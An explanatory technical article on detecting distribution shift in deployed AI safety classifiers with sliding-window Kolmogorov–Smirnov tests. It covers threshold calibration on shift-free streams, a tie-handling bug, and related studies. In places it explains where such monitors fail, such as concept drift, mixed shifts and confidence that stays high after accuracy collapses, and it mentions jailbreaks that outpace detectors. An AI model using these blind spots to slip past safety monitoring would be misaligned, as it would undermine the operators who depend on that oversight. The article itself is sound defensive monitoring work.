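# Detecting distribution shift in deployed safety classifiers with sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

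## Why a safety classifier can fail without anyone noticing

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that screens an AI application's traffic for harmful content. It gives each user prompt or application reply a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the text is unsafe. Developers train the classifier and choose its settings using text from some past period, but traffic changes afterwards. People find new ways to phrase harmful requests, the mix of users changes, and the operator may rewrite its rules. Statisticians call this distribution shift, and it can make a classifier much worse while the software around it keeps running normally.

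One easy safeguard is to compare the classifier's scores on recent traffic with stored scores from normal traffic, and to raise an alarm when the two differ too much. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which dates from the 1930s, measures that difference. This method tracks only scores, although operators care about the classifier's mistakes.

### From a score to a verdict

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an application submits every pair of prompt and response to the classifier and passes or blocks the pair depending on whether the classifier returns "safe" or "unsafe". The classifier bases this verdict on a score. Some classifiers, known as encoders, have a final layer (a classification head) that outputs the score directly. Others, known as decoders, are language models that answer in words, such as Meta's Llama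 Guard 3, and their score is the probability they assign to the answer "unsafe".

A cut-off turns the classifier's score into a decision. Operators often choose it based on the consequences they can accept, rather than using the obvious value of one half. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic set cut-offs so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial run, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead looked for cut-offs that caught at least 85% of toxic comments. They tried every value from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and, among those that met this requirement, kept the one with the best overall balance of errors.

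Both procedures fit the cut-off to a particular body of text. A cut-off that flags 0.1% of last year's conversations may flag quite a different share of next year's, and may also catch a different share of the harmful ones.

### Correct labels come late or never

To measure a classifier's accuracy, an operator needs the correct label for each input, which is the verdict the operator's written policy would give. Human reviewers or a larger language model acting as a judge can supply these labels. Sandoval and Topcu treat such a judge as available offline but impractical to run on every item of live traffic. This is almost true by definition, because a judge cheap and fast enough to run on everything would replace the classifier.

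Labels arrive in batches, some time after the classifier has made its decisions. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), the most direct study of KS monitoring for safety classifiers, gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy slips from 95% to 80%. Nothing signals an error until labels come in, and a periodic evaluation may find the problem only after days or weeks. The paper is a single-author preprint whose latest version lists nineteen corrections to the one before, so its measurements need some caution, but the late-label problem does not depend on them. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observes that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, whereas many bugs in ordinary software stop the program from compiling or trigger a warning when it runs.

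Reviewing a random sample is of limited help because harmful traffic is usually rare. Suppose that one input in a thousand is harmful and that the classifier misses 5% of those. Then one input in 20,000 is a missed harm, and a reviewer who labels 2,000 random inputs will find no misses about nine times in ten. If the miss rate quadruples to 20%, the reviewer will still find none about two times in three. These numbers are illustrative, but not extreme.

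Operators can track some figures without labels, most naturally the share of traffic that the classifier blocks. Sandoval and Topcu point out that harmful traffic the classifier misses is counted as passed, so it doesn't change the block count. Complaints are similarly one-sided, because users may complain when the application blocks a harmless question, but those who wanted a harmful answer and got one have no reason to.

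### Three changes, and which of them move the scores

Two distributions describe the traffic a classifier receives. The first, p(x), is how often each kind of input x occurs, and the second, p(y|x), is how likely each label y is to be correct for a given input. The classifier computes its score from x alone, so unless someone alters the classifier, the distribution of scores can change only if p(x) changes.

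The most familiar case is covariate shift, in which new kinds of input change the input distribution p(x) but the correct label for any given text stays the same. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a language model's safety training, are an example. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a detector trained on one month of jailbreaks missed 0.2% of them at first and 5.5% nine months later. Whether the score distribution changes depends on how the classifier scores the new inputs. If they score 0.4 where ordinary questions score 0.02, the change is visible, but if they also score 0.02, the score distribution stays the same.

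The proportion of harmful inputs can also change while harmful and harmless texts each look the same as before, which is called label shift. For example, users of a forum might share the application's address, raising the harmful share from 1% to 5%. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful inputs both before and after the change would then miss five harmful inputs per thousand inputs overall, up from one.

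*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured the effect on a related system that answers a query only when an acceptance rule permits. Out-of-scope queries made up 6.25% of the evaluation data. When they made up 30%, the original rule's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) fell to 0.753. Correcting for the exact new proportion brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries.

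Label shift moves the scores if the classifier scores harmful and harmless texts differently. Rabanser and colleagues use a more precise result from earlier work by Lipton. If label shift is the only change, and the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each verdict to each true class) is invertible, then the distribution of verdicts changes whenever the distribution of inputs does. With two classes, the matrix is invertible as long as the classifier flags harmful and harmless inputs at different rates. The change in scores can still be small. If only 4% of traffic has changed, no point on the cumulative curve of scores can move by more than 0.04.

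Monitoring a classifier's scores cannot detect concept drift, a change in the rule for what counts as harmful, because the classifier gives each text the same score before and after the change. But it may miss more violations under the new rule. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause to a written policy that made it a violation for an assistant to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contained nothing explicitly harmful. Two of their three classifiers had learned from content categories alone. On one dataset, these two caught violations of the new clause about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the clauses they had trained on.

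*Available Guardrails* reaches a similar conclusion about repair: when the inputs are unchanged, comparing old and new inputs gives no information about how to make a correction. Only fresh labels help. With 5% of the rule changed, relabelling restored precision to 0.913, but only by roughly halving the share of queries answered. With 10% changed, the recalibrated system answered no queries.

In practice, the changes occur together. Leong's test streams, for instance, switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which changes both the wording and the proportion of harmful prompts. An alarm on such a stream does not distinguish between the two changes.

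### A simulated failure that confidence did not reveal

A classifier can also fail when user behavior has not changed. Some classifiers take as input an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text internally. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system uses internal representations of this kind. If the operator updates the language model, the embeddings change, and the same texts reach the classifier as numbers unlike those it was trained on.

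Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026). They took 10,000 reader comments from news sites, half of which crowdworkers had judged toxic, and embedded each comment with two models of the Qwen family. They trained a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) on 7,000 of the embeddings and kept 2,000 for testing. They then froze the classifier and disturbed the test embeddings by increasing amounts, either adding random noise to every coordinate, pushing every embedding in one fixed direction, or rotating them all.

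The study's main measure is ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 100% and random guessing gives 50%. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it measures whether the scores carry any information at all.

ROC-AUC fell by less than 5% at noise settings below 0.01, but at about 0.02 it fell from 85% to 50%. Mean confidence, where confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to whichever verdict it gives, fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of the comments the classifier got wrong. The 72% is best treated as approximate, since other figures in the paper (38.4% of all test comments confidently wrong, at an accuracy of 51.7%) would put it nearer 80%.

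A linear classifier adds up the weighted coordinates of an embedding and converts the total into a probability, with totals far from zero giving probabilities near 0 or 1. Noise in the embedding adds a random amount to the total, which can flip its sign and change the classification. But the noise does not pull totals towards zero, where probabilities near 0.5 would indicate uncertainty.

The study by Sahoo and colleagues is good evidence that confidence can stay high after the ranking has broken down, but weak evidence about how often real updates cause this. They describe the noise as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree, which cannot be right for the random noise. In their formula, 0.02 is the typical noise in each coordinate. Across 896 coordinates, this adds up to a vector of length 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees.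 The collapse under a push in one fixed direction is also hard to explain, because adding the same vector to every embedding changes every total by the same amount and, before rescaling, leaves the ranking unchanged. They acknowledge in an appendix that the simulated drift may not resemble what a model update does.

### Comparing two batches of scores

Mean confidence is a crude measure to monitor because very different sets of scores can have the same average. A cumulative distribution keeps all the information. It gives the share of scores at or below each value between 0 and 1, and its curve rises from 0 to 1. If 95% of the stored scores but only 80% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, the two curves are 0.15 apart at that value.

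A two-sample test measures how much two batches of classifier scores differ and uses that difference to judge whether they could plausibly have come from the same source. Even batches from identical traffic will differ by chance, so the test needs a threshold. If chance alone pushes the difference over the threshold, the result is a false alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but the test then misses small shifts or detects them later. Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of detecting shift and found that two-sample tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier did best overall. Their data were images of digits and everyday objects, so the result supports the approach but doesn't show how well it works on prompts.

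The figures from Sahoo and colleagues allow a rough check on what such a test could add. The difference between two means equals the net area between the two cumulative curves, which cannot exceed the largest gap between the curves times the width of the range. Confidence runs from 0.5 to 1, so a fall of 0.12 in its mean implies a gap of at least 0.24 between the confidence curves, and of at least 0.12 between the curves of the scores themselves. Sahoo and colleagues hold that detecting these failures takes labelled data, but they ran no two-sample test, and such a test could detect a gap of 0.12 given enough scores.

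The monitor that Leong studies repeats this comparison after every input. Before monitoring begins, the operator stores a fixed reference set of n scores from normal traffic. The monitor keeps a window of the most recent w scores (100 or 200 in Leong's main experiment), and each new score replaces the oldest. The monitor then computes a statistic, D, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the window and the reference. It raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold, h, which the operator has chosen beforehand by running the monitor on streams known to contain no shift.

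## Computing the KS statistic over a sliding window

The monitor uses only the n scores in the reference and the w scores in the window. It does not use the text of the prompts, so the same code works for any classifier that outputs a number.

### The procedure

For any value x between 0 and 1, let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x, and let F_window(x) be the same share for the window. The KS statistic is the largest absolute difference between the two:

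D = sup |F_window(x) − F_ref(x)|

Here "sup" (supremum) means the largest value over all x. Each curve is a staircase that rises only at the scores in its own list, so the monitor only has to check the scores that occur in one list or the other. It then works as follows:

1. Collect n scores from normal traffic, sort them and store them.
2. Score the next input and add the score to the window. If the window now holds more than w scores, remove the oldest.
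3. If the warm-up period is over, compute D.
4. Raise an alarm if D is above the threshold h.
5. Go back to step 2.

The warm-up period gives the window time to fill, because a curve built from a handful of scores is very uneven. Against a reference of 100 scores, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 0.45 one time in twenty when the window holds ten scores, compared with about 0.19 when it holds 100. With a reference collected in advance, the warm-up takes w inputs. In Leong's main experiment it takes 2w, because the monitor uses the first w scores of each stream as its reference and the next w to fill the window. At w = 200, the monitor can't raise an alarm during the first 400 inputs, and a shift that begins in the first 200 would contaminate the reference.

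After that, each step takes little computation. If both lists are sorted, a single pass through them finds D in about w + n comparisons, or 600 for a window of 100 and a reference of 500. Keeping the window sorted means inserting one score and deleting another. Llama Guard 3, one of the classifiers Leong tested, has 8 billion parameters and performs billions of arithmetic operations for every word it processes, so the monitor adds almost nothing to the total computation.

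Replacing one score changes the window's empirical CDF by at most 1/w at any point, so D also changes by at most 1/w per input. With w = 100, D takes at least 15 inputs to rise from 0.05 to 0.20, however extreme the new scores are.

### An example by hand

Suppose the reference holds the ten scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, and the window holds the five scores 0, 0, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.9. The two lists contain eight distinct values, and the curves compare as follows.

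| Score x | Share of reference at or below x | Share of window at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

D is 0.4, reached at a score of 0.3. All ten reference scores are at or below 0.3, but only three of the five window scores are. If the next input scores 0.7 and replaces one of the zeros, only two of the five window scores are at or below 0.3, and D rises to 0.6. This increase of 0.2 is the largest change one new score can make to D in a window of five.

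If a classifier blocks everything above a cut-off of 0.5, the blocked share is 0% in the reference and 40% in the window. The share at or below the cut-off is one point on each curve, so D is always at least as large as the change in the blocked share. It can be much larger, because D depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them. If the two high window scores were 0.31 and 0.32 instead of 0.6 and 0.9, D would still be 0.4, although the classifier would block neither input. If all the reference scores were below 0.001 and all the window scores were between 0.001 and 0.002, D would be 1, its highest possible value, although the classifier would block nothing in either sample.

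The KS statistic D has no sign, so a window of unusually low scores can give the same value as a window of unusually high ones. To find the direction of the shift, an operator can have the monitor record where the gap between the two cumulative distribution curves was largest and which curve was higher there.

### Tied scores and an error in Leong's code

When the same score occurs in both lists, both curves jump at that score, and a correct program compares them on the same side of the jump. An earlier version of Leong's code compared the reference curve at the score with the window curve just below it. In the example above, half of the reference scores are at or below 0 and no window score is below 0, so this comparison gives a gap of 0.5 at 0 instead of 0.1. The program would then return a D of 0.5 instead of 0.4. If the window were an exact copy of the reference, D should be 0, but the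 faulty comparison would again give 0.5.

This mistake is easy to make because the same comparison is correct in the one-sample KS test, which compares a sample with a continuous theoretical curve. That test has to check both sides of each jump in the sample's step function, and it can use the same curve value for both because the curve has no jumps. The comparison is not valid when the reference is also a step function, since the reference may jump at the same point.

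Ties matter for safety classifiers because most traffic is harmless and scores close to 0. Suppose an application rounds scores to two decimals and 80% of normal traffic rounds to 0.00. If the window contains at least one such score, a D computed with ties mishandled cannot fall below 0.8, which hides any shift with a smaller true D.

The correction hardly changed Leong's results. Leong reran all 800 test streams with the old and the new code, using the same stored scores. The first alarm moved in 92 streams, 90 of which involved the two decoder classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. In those 92 streams, it came two inputs later on average, with changes ranging from 5 inputs earlier to 28 later. The mean detection delay (the number of inputs between the start of the shift and the first alarm after it) rose from 39.60 to 39.75 at w = 100. With the old code, the monitor raised an alarm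 after the shift and none on a matching stream without a shift in 693 of the 800 cases, compared with 694 with the new code.

Exact ties seem to have been rare in the data, although Leong describes the scores as heavily tied near 0. When Leong recomputed the eight alarm thresholds with the corrected code, seven stayed the same and the other fell only from 0.1650 to 0.1627. If a large share of the scores had been exactly equal, the faulty code would have produced much higher thresholds than the corrected code. The same mistake could have a far bigger effect for an operator who rounds scores before storing them.

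### How large a gap chance can produce

For a single comparison that the operator has fixed in advance, there is a standard formula for the critical value, the gap that chance exceeds with probability α:

critical value = √(−ln(α/2) / 2) × √(1/w + 1/n)

The formula holds for large samples of independent scores without ties. It comes from the approximation that, without a shift, D exceeds t × √(1/w + 1/n) with probability about 2·exp(−2t²). The exponential is the approximate chance of such a gap in one direction, and the factor of 2 covers both directions. Setting the full probability equal to α and solving for t gives the first square root in the formula, which is 1.358 at α = 0.05. The second square root depends only on the sample sizes.

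| Window size w | n = 100 | n = 500 | Unlimited reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.235 | 0.201 | 0.192 |
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.149 | 0.136 |
| 200 | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.096 |

*Critical values at α = 0.05*

Enlarging the reference from 100 to 500 scores lowers the critical value for a window of 100 from 0.192 to 0.149. This takes little extra work because the operator collects the reference only once, and it doesn't slow the window's response to a shift. Enlarging the reference beyond 500 lowers the critical value only slightly more. A larger window also lowers the critical value, but takes longer to fill with shifted inputs.

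For the hand-worked example, with w = 5 and n = 10, the formula gives about 0.74. The formula is only a rough guide for so few scores, but a D of 0.4 would clearly be unremarkable, even though two of the five window scores are higher than every reference score.

The critical value does not depend on the distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties. D depends only on which positions in the merged, sorted list belong to the window and which to the reference. When both sets of scores come from the same source, every arrangement is equally likely, whether the scores cluster near 0 or spread evenly.

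Ties make the test conservative, meaning that its false alarm rate is below α. We can think of tied scores as distinct numbers that the application rounded to the same value. Rounding merges the group into a single jump in each curve, which removes any gap between the curves within the group and leaves gaps outside it unchanged. D therefore shrinks or stays the same, while the critical value does not change.

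The effect can be large. Suppose 90% of scores are 0 and the rest are 1, with 100 scores in both the window and the reference. D is then the difference between the share of 1s in the window and the share in the reference, and without a shift it passes 0.192 less than one time in 10,000 rather than one time in 20. The test also becomes much less sensitive. If the share of 1s in the window doubled from 10% to 20%, D would pass 0.192 only about 3% of the time.

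The monitor makes a new comparison after every input, so operators set the threshold h from shift-free streams rather than using this critical value.

### Earlier versions of the method

Leong presents the sliding-window KS test as a standard tool. Researchers had been applying KS tests to classifier outputs since the late 2010s, mostly with images rather than text.

*KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, first published in 2019) monitors image classifiers through their confidence scores. It compares stored scores from a validation set with separate batches of new scores, perhaps one batch an hour, instead of sliding a window along one input at a time. It first converts each new score to its position among the validation scores, so that a score equal to the validation median becomes 0.5. In normal operation these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the KS test only has to compare their cumulative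 distribution with a straight line.

This reference curve has no jumps because the program draws straight lines between the stored scores, so the comparison that went wrong in Leong's code is correct here. However, the method needs distinct reference scores, and Sun and Lampert suggest adding a little random noise to separate any that are equal.

They worked with batches because single scores carried too little information. One of their experiments used photographs of animals from ten classes that the networks had not trained on. The confidence scores for these photographs overlapped so much with those for ordinary images that no test on a single score could have had a detection rate more than 20 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

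With batches of 1,000 and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, KS(conf) reached a detection rate of 100%, averaged over five networks, in each of 15 conditions, including unfamiliar animals, video frames and a single repeated image. A simpler test for low average confidence completely missed four of the ten animal classes, including the bobcat, for which the networks were more confident than usual. In some easier cases, though, KS(conf) needed slightly larger batches than the simpler tests.

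These results are encouraging for a safety monitor, but the conditions were favourable. Every image in a shifted batch came from the new source, and 1,000 scores is five to ten times as many as Leong's windows hold. Batches of 50 to 100 were enough for the video frames, but the mixed animal photographs needed 1,000 to 5,000.

To compare shift tests, Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers, for instance with a neural network trained to compress images or by using an existing classifier's class probabilities. They then either ran a KS test on each number separately or tested the whole list at once with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that compares samples with several numbers per item. When they ran K separate KS tests, they declared a shift only if at least one p-value was below α/K. This Bonferroni correction stops the false-alarm rate from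 growing with the number of tests. A safety classifier with a single score needs only one test, so it doesn't need the correction.

KS tests on the class probabilities, the best method overall, detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 test images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The best MMD variant detected 43% with 100 images and 61% with 1,000. A test that used only the classifier's verdicts detected 22% with 100 images and 46% with 1,000. The comparison with the verdict test is not exact because that test used a different statistic. Still, the difference is a good reason to monitor scores rather than just the share of traffic a classifier blocks.

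The KS tests detected fewer shifts when only part of the data was affected. With 10% of the images altered, they detected 25% of shifts using 100 images and 54% using 1,000. They could also detect differences of no practical importance. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically clear difference between the original training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the two sets have slightly different shapes. Their check for harmful shifts classed this difference as harmless. They left data streams to future work because neighbouring inputs in a stream tend to resemble each other.

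*Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (Raab, Heusinger and Schleif, 2020) applies the KS test to streams with a detector called KSWIN (Kolmogorov–Smirnov Windowing). KSWIN keeps a single sliding window, with no frozen reference, and compares the r newest points with r points drawn at random from the older part. It runs a separate test on each input feature.

KSWIN signals a change when the gap exceeds √(−ln α / r). This is the standard formula for two samples of size r, except that it has ln α in place of ln(α/2). At α = 0.05 and r = 100, the threshold is 0.173 instead of 0.192, which roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm in a single comparison. The same rule appears in *skmultiflow.drift detection.KSWIN*, part of the documentation for scikit-multiflow, a Python library for data streams. Raab and colleagues chose much stricter settings, r = 30 and α = 0.0001,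 under which only a gap above 0.55 counts as a change.

They used KSWIN inside a classifier that retrains itself on the newest points after each detection, and they report that it stayed stable during changes and adapted quickly. They argue that retraining does no harm even when nothing has changed, so false alarms mattered little in this design. False alarms matter more to a safety team that has to investigate each one. They also assumed that the inputs change whenever the correct labels do, which is not true when an operator rewrites its content policy and the traffic stays the same.

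KSWIN is still in use, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) evaluates a version that tracks a classifier's errors, which requires correct labels. If each prediction is either right or wrong, the KS statistic for two windows of errors is the difference between their error rates, so comparing whole distributions has no advantage over comparing averages.

For a safety monitor, the main weakness of KSWIN's design is that the comparison sample changes along with the traffic. With a window of 100 points and r = 30, the gap between the two samples after an abrupt shift is largest when the 30 newest points are all shifted and the older 70 are not. After 100 inputs the whole window is shifted, so the two samples look alike again and the detector stops raising alarms even though the shift continues. A slow change may never produce a large gap. Raab and colleagues point out that conditions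 that keep alternating are also a problem, because the random sample from the older points may contain the same mixture as the newest ones.

With Leong's frozen reference, D stays high as long as the scores differ from those of the original traffic. But the operator has to collect a clean reference before monitoring starts and later decide when to renew it.

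## Setting the alarm threshold from shift-free streams

When the window and the reference each hold 100 scores, chance alone pushes D above 0.192 in 5% of comparisons. That is too often for a monitor that repeats the comparison after every input, because a single high D triggers a false alarm. In Leong's main experiment at w = 100, a 500-input null stream (one with no shift) allows about 300 comparisons, since the warm-up takes the first 200 inputs. If the comparisons were independent, 14 of them would produce at least one false alarm about half the time (1 − 0.95^14 = 0.51), and 300 would almost certainly produce one.

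### False alarms from an uncorrected test

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of repeated testing in a related setting. Many companies use a language model as a judge to score their product's replies, and the judge's provider may update it without notice. To catch such updates, Li kept 200 items with human ratings and had the judge rescore one of them after every fifth item of traffic. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings should stay stable as long as the judge doesn't change.

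One test Li tried on these gaps was a rolling z-test, which compares the average of the most recent observations with a baseline, in units of the variation expected by chance. Li calls it the industry default. Li ran it at the 5% level after every new observation, without any correction. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, which gave 240 observations. Li used 60 streams built from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant replies, and 60 built from TL;DR, a collection of rated summaries. When the judge did not change, the test raised an alarm on 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the TL;DR streams.

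In the streams where the judge changed at item 300, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 10 of the 60 TL;DR streams, and after it in all the others. An alarm from this test is therefore weak evidence of a change, because the test raised one in every stream with a change and in about 70% of those without. Repetition may not explain all the excess false alarms, since Li scored replies on five qualities and summaries on four, and testing several series at once also adds false alarms.

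The corrections in monitoring software may not account for repeated testing. The KS detector in Seldon's *Alibi Detect*, a Python library, can apply a Bonferroni or a false-discovery-rate correction, but both adjust for the number of features in a batch, not for the number of batches. When each input has a single score, neither correction has any effect, so an operator who ran the detector after every input with a p-value cut-off of 0.05 would be repeating an uncorrected test, much like the one Li tried.

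### Overlapping windows and simple corrections

The obvious remedy is a Bonferroni correction over time, which divides the 5% among the 300 comparisons. The formula for a single comparison then gives a threshold of 0.306 for a reference of 100 scores and 0.237 for a reference of 500. This keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% however the comparisons depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary because consecutive windows share all but one score. If D is well below the threshold in one window, the next comparison adds almost no risk of a false alarm.

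Another shortcut is to count only non-overlapping windows. Four fit into the monitored part of a 500-input stream, and dividing 5% by four gives thresholds of 0.225 and 0.175. But this ignores the windows in between, and D may pass the threshold in one of those.

The effective number of tests lies somewhere between 4 and 300. It is hard to work out because every window is compared with the same reference, so even windows with no scores in common give correlated results. If the reference happens to contain too few high scores, every later window will seem to contain too many. At any given point on the cumulative distribution curves, the gaps between the reference and two non-overlapping windows have a correlation of w/(w + n), where w is the window size and n is the reference size. For windows of 100 scores, this is 0.5 with a reference of 100 and 0.17 with a reference of 500.

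### Calibration on null streams

Leong avoids the problem by measuring how high D gets when nothing has changed:

1. Take 50 streams of scores from harmless prompts, with no shift in them.
2. Run the complete monitor on each stream and record the largest D.
3. Set h at the 97th percentile of the 50 recorded values.

This works because a stream raises an alarm exactly when its largest D is above h, so the share of null streams with a false alarm equals the share of maxima above h. The maxima already reflect the correlation between windows, the length of the stream and any tied scores, so the operator doesn't have to work out the effective number of tests.

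Two thresholds from one of Leong's later experiments show how much repeated testing matters. Both are for DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter encoder classifier, with a window of 100.

| Reference size n | One comparison | Four separate windows | 300 comparisons | Leong's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.225 | 0.306 | 0.292 |
| 500 | 0.149 | 0.175 | 0.237 | 0.187 |

*The three middle columns come from the formula, at a 5% false-alarm rate for a 500-input stream. The last column comes from null streams.*

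Both measured thresholds lie between the two shortcuts. With a reference of 100, calibration raised the threshold by about half, from 0.192 to 0.292. According to the formula, D would exceed 0.292 by chance in only one comparison in 2,500.

The increase is smaller when there are fewer comparisons. At w = 200, a 500-input stream has only about 100 comparisons after the warm-up, and Leong's threshold for Llama Guard 3 is 0.163, compared with 0.136 for a single comparison.

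The threshold of 0.187 may be too low because Leong seems to have taken the calibration windows from the same 500 scores that made up the reference. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, call the resulting error window-sharing bias. A window whose scores are also in the reference resembles the reference more closely than new traffic would, so D and the threshold both come out too small.

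The size of the error depends on how the windows were drawn. If each window was a random 100 of the 500 reference scores, drawn without repeats, the typical gap would be about 18% smaller than it is for new traffic. With repeats, it would be about 9% smaller. Correcting for this would put the threshold between 0.20 and 0.23. An operator can avoid the bias by keeping the reference and calibration scores separate.

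The null streams in Leong's main experiment have other weaknesses. They all come from one pool of 1,000 harmless prompts and start 50 prompts apart, so neighbouring full-length streams share 450 of their 500 prompts. Some streams are shorter than 500 inputs, which gives D fewer chances to reach a high value and tends to lower the threshold.

The streams that Leong later used to measure false alarms contain the same 500 prompts as one of the calibration streams. The measured rates, which range from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier, are therefore not an independent check on the thresholds.

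### How precise a threshold from 50 streams is

Fifty null streams are few for estimating a 97th percentile, even if the streams are independent. The figures below are calculated from the standard theory of order statistics, not measured by Leong.

Suppose an operator has the maxima of N independent null streams, with no two exactly equal, and sets h at the k-th smallest. Now add the maximum of one new null stream and sort all N + 1 values. Since the new stream is no different from the others, its maximum is equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 places. It is above h if it lands in one of the top N + 1 − k, so on average

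probability of a false alarm = (N + 1 − k) / (N + 1)

With N = 50 shift-free streams, the usual way of computing a 97th percentile puts the threshold about halfway between the 48th and 49th maxima, in ascending order. A new shift-free stream has a 3/51 (5.9%) chance of exceeding the 48th and a 2/51 (3.9%) chance of exceeding the 49th. The average false-alarm rate is therefore between 4% and 6%, rather than the 3% a reader might expect from a 97th percentile.

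An operator calibrates only once, though, and the rate for that one threshold may be far from the average. To see how far, we can replace each of the N maxima with the probability that a new null stream would exceed it. These probabilities behave like N independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The k-th smallest maximum has the (N + 1 − k)-th smallest probability, which follows a Beta(N + 1 − k, k) distribution.

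| Null streams N | Threshold set at | Average false-alarm rate | 95% range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48th smallest maximum | 5.9% | 1.3% to 13.7% |
| 50 | 49th smallest maximum | 3.9% | 0.5% to 10.6% |
| 200 | 194th smallest maximum | 3.5% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 970th smallest maximum | 3.1% | 2.1% to 4.3% |

The ranges for N = 50 are so wide that two operators who followed the same procedure on the same classifier could easily get false-alarm rates of 2% and 10%. A direct count supports this. A threshold set at the 49th-smallest of 50 maxima has a true false-alarm rate above 10% only if at most one of the 50 streams has a maximum in the top 10% of possible maxima, which happens about 3% of the time. For the 48th-smallest, at most two streams can have maxima in that range, which happens about 11% of the time.

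Leong acknowledges that the threshold is a noisy estimate but did not test whether this noise explains the differences in false-alarm rates between classifiers. The streams also overlap so much that they carry less information than 50 independent ones, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than it appears in the table.

In Li's experiments, calibrated thresholds missed their target false-alarm rate. Li used 60 shift-free streams to set the threshold of a Page–Hinkley detector, which adds up deviations from the usual average, with a target of 10%. The detector then raised false alarms on 8% of new streams for one dataset and 3% for the other. In a separate comparison with the same target, the false-alarm rate was 11.7% for Page–Hinkley and 26.7% for Shiryaev–Roberts, another classical detector.

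For 60 independent null streams and a 90th-percentile threshold, the same Beta calculation gives a 95% range of about 5% to 20%. Calibration noise could easily account for the 11.7% but is a less convincing explanation for the 26.7%, even allowing for the extra noise from testing on a limited number of streams.

The simple fix is to use more null streams. A thousand separate streams of 500 inputs take 500,000 scores, which a service with a million inputs a day collects in half a day. If scores are independent and have no ties, the KS statistic D has the same null distribution for every classifier, so an operator could instead produce any number of null streams with a random-number generator, using the right w, n, warm-up and length.

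Real scores are still necessary if they contain many ties, or if neighbouring inputs resemble one another, as inputs from the same conversation do. The scores also have to come from traffic similar to what the monitor will receive.

### The rate depends on the length of the stream

A calibrated false-alarm rate applies only to streams of the length used in calibration. On a longer stream, the KS statistic D is more likely to exceed the threshold by chance. If the operator calibrates on longer shift-free streams instead, the threshold rises and the monitor misses more shifts.

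An experiment by Leong gives some idea of how many detections this loses. Paraphrased harmful prompts gradually entered a stream of harmless ones until they made up 20% of the traffic. With a threshold set from 30 null streams of 500 inputs, the monitor detected the change in 87% of 30 test streams. With a threshold set from 30 null streams of 800 inputs, it detected the change in 73%. Part of this difference may be noise because 30 null streams are so few, but a threshold set from 200 null streams of 800 inputs gave a similar figure, 67%.

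Live monitoring runs for far longer than 800 inputs. A service with a million inputs a day goes through 2,000 stretches of 500, so a false-alarm rate of 5% per stretch would mean roughly 100 false alarms a day. The number could be as high as 170, because at w = 100 alarms can occur only in the last 300 inputs of Leong's null streams, while in continuous use they can occur at any time. These would be separate episodes, and each would probably keep D near or above the threshold for several inputs because D changes slowly.

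The figure of 100 is an average, and individual monitors could be far from it. In Leong's main experiment every stream supplies its own reference, so the false-alarm rate averages over good and bad references. A deployed monitor, however, may keep one reference for months. Suppose the reference holds 100 scores and the threshold is 0.292. If the reference matched normal traffic perfectly, the chance of a false alarm under the formula would be about one in 13 million per comparison. But one reference in 20 differs from normal traffic by more than 0.136 at some point on the curve. If a difference of that size were near the middle of the distribution, the chance would be about one in 1,000.

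At n = 100, nearly all false alarms come from a minority of unlucky references. With the same threshold, some operators would have almost no false alarms and others would have hundreds a day. The difference is much smaller with a reference of 500. At a threshold of 0.187, a similarly unlucky reference raises the chance of a false alarm per comparison only about threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

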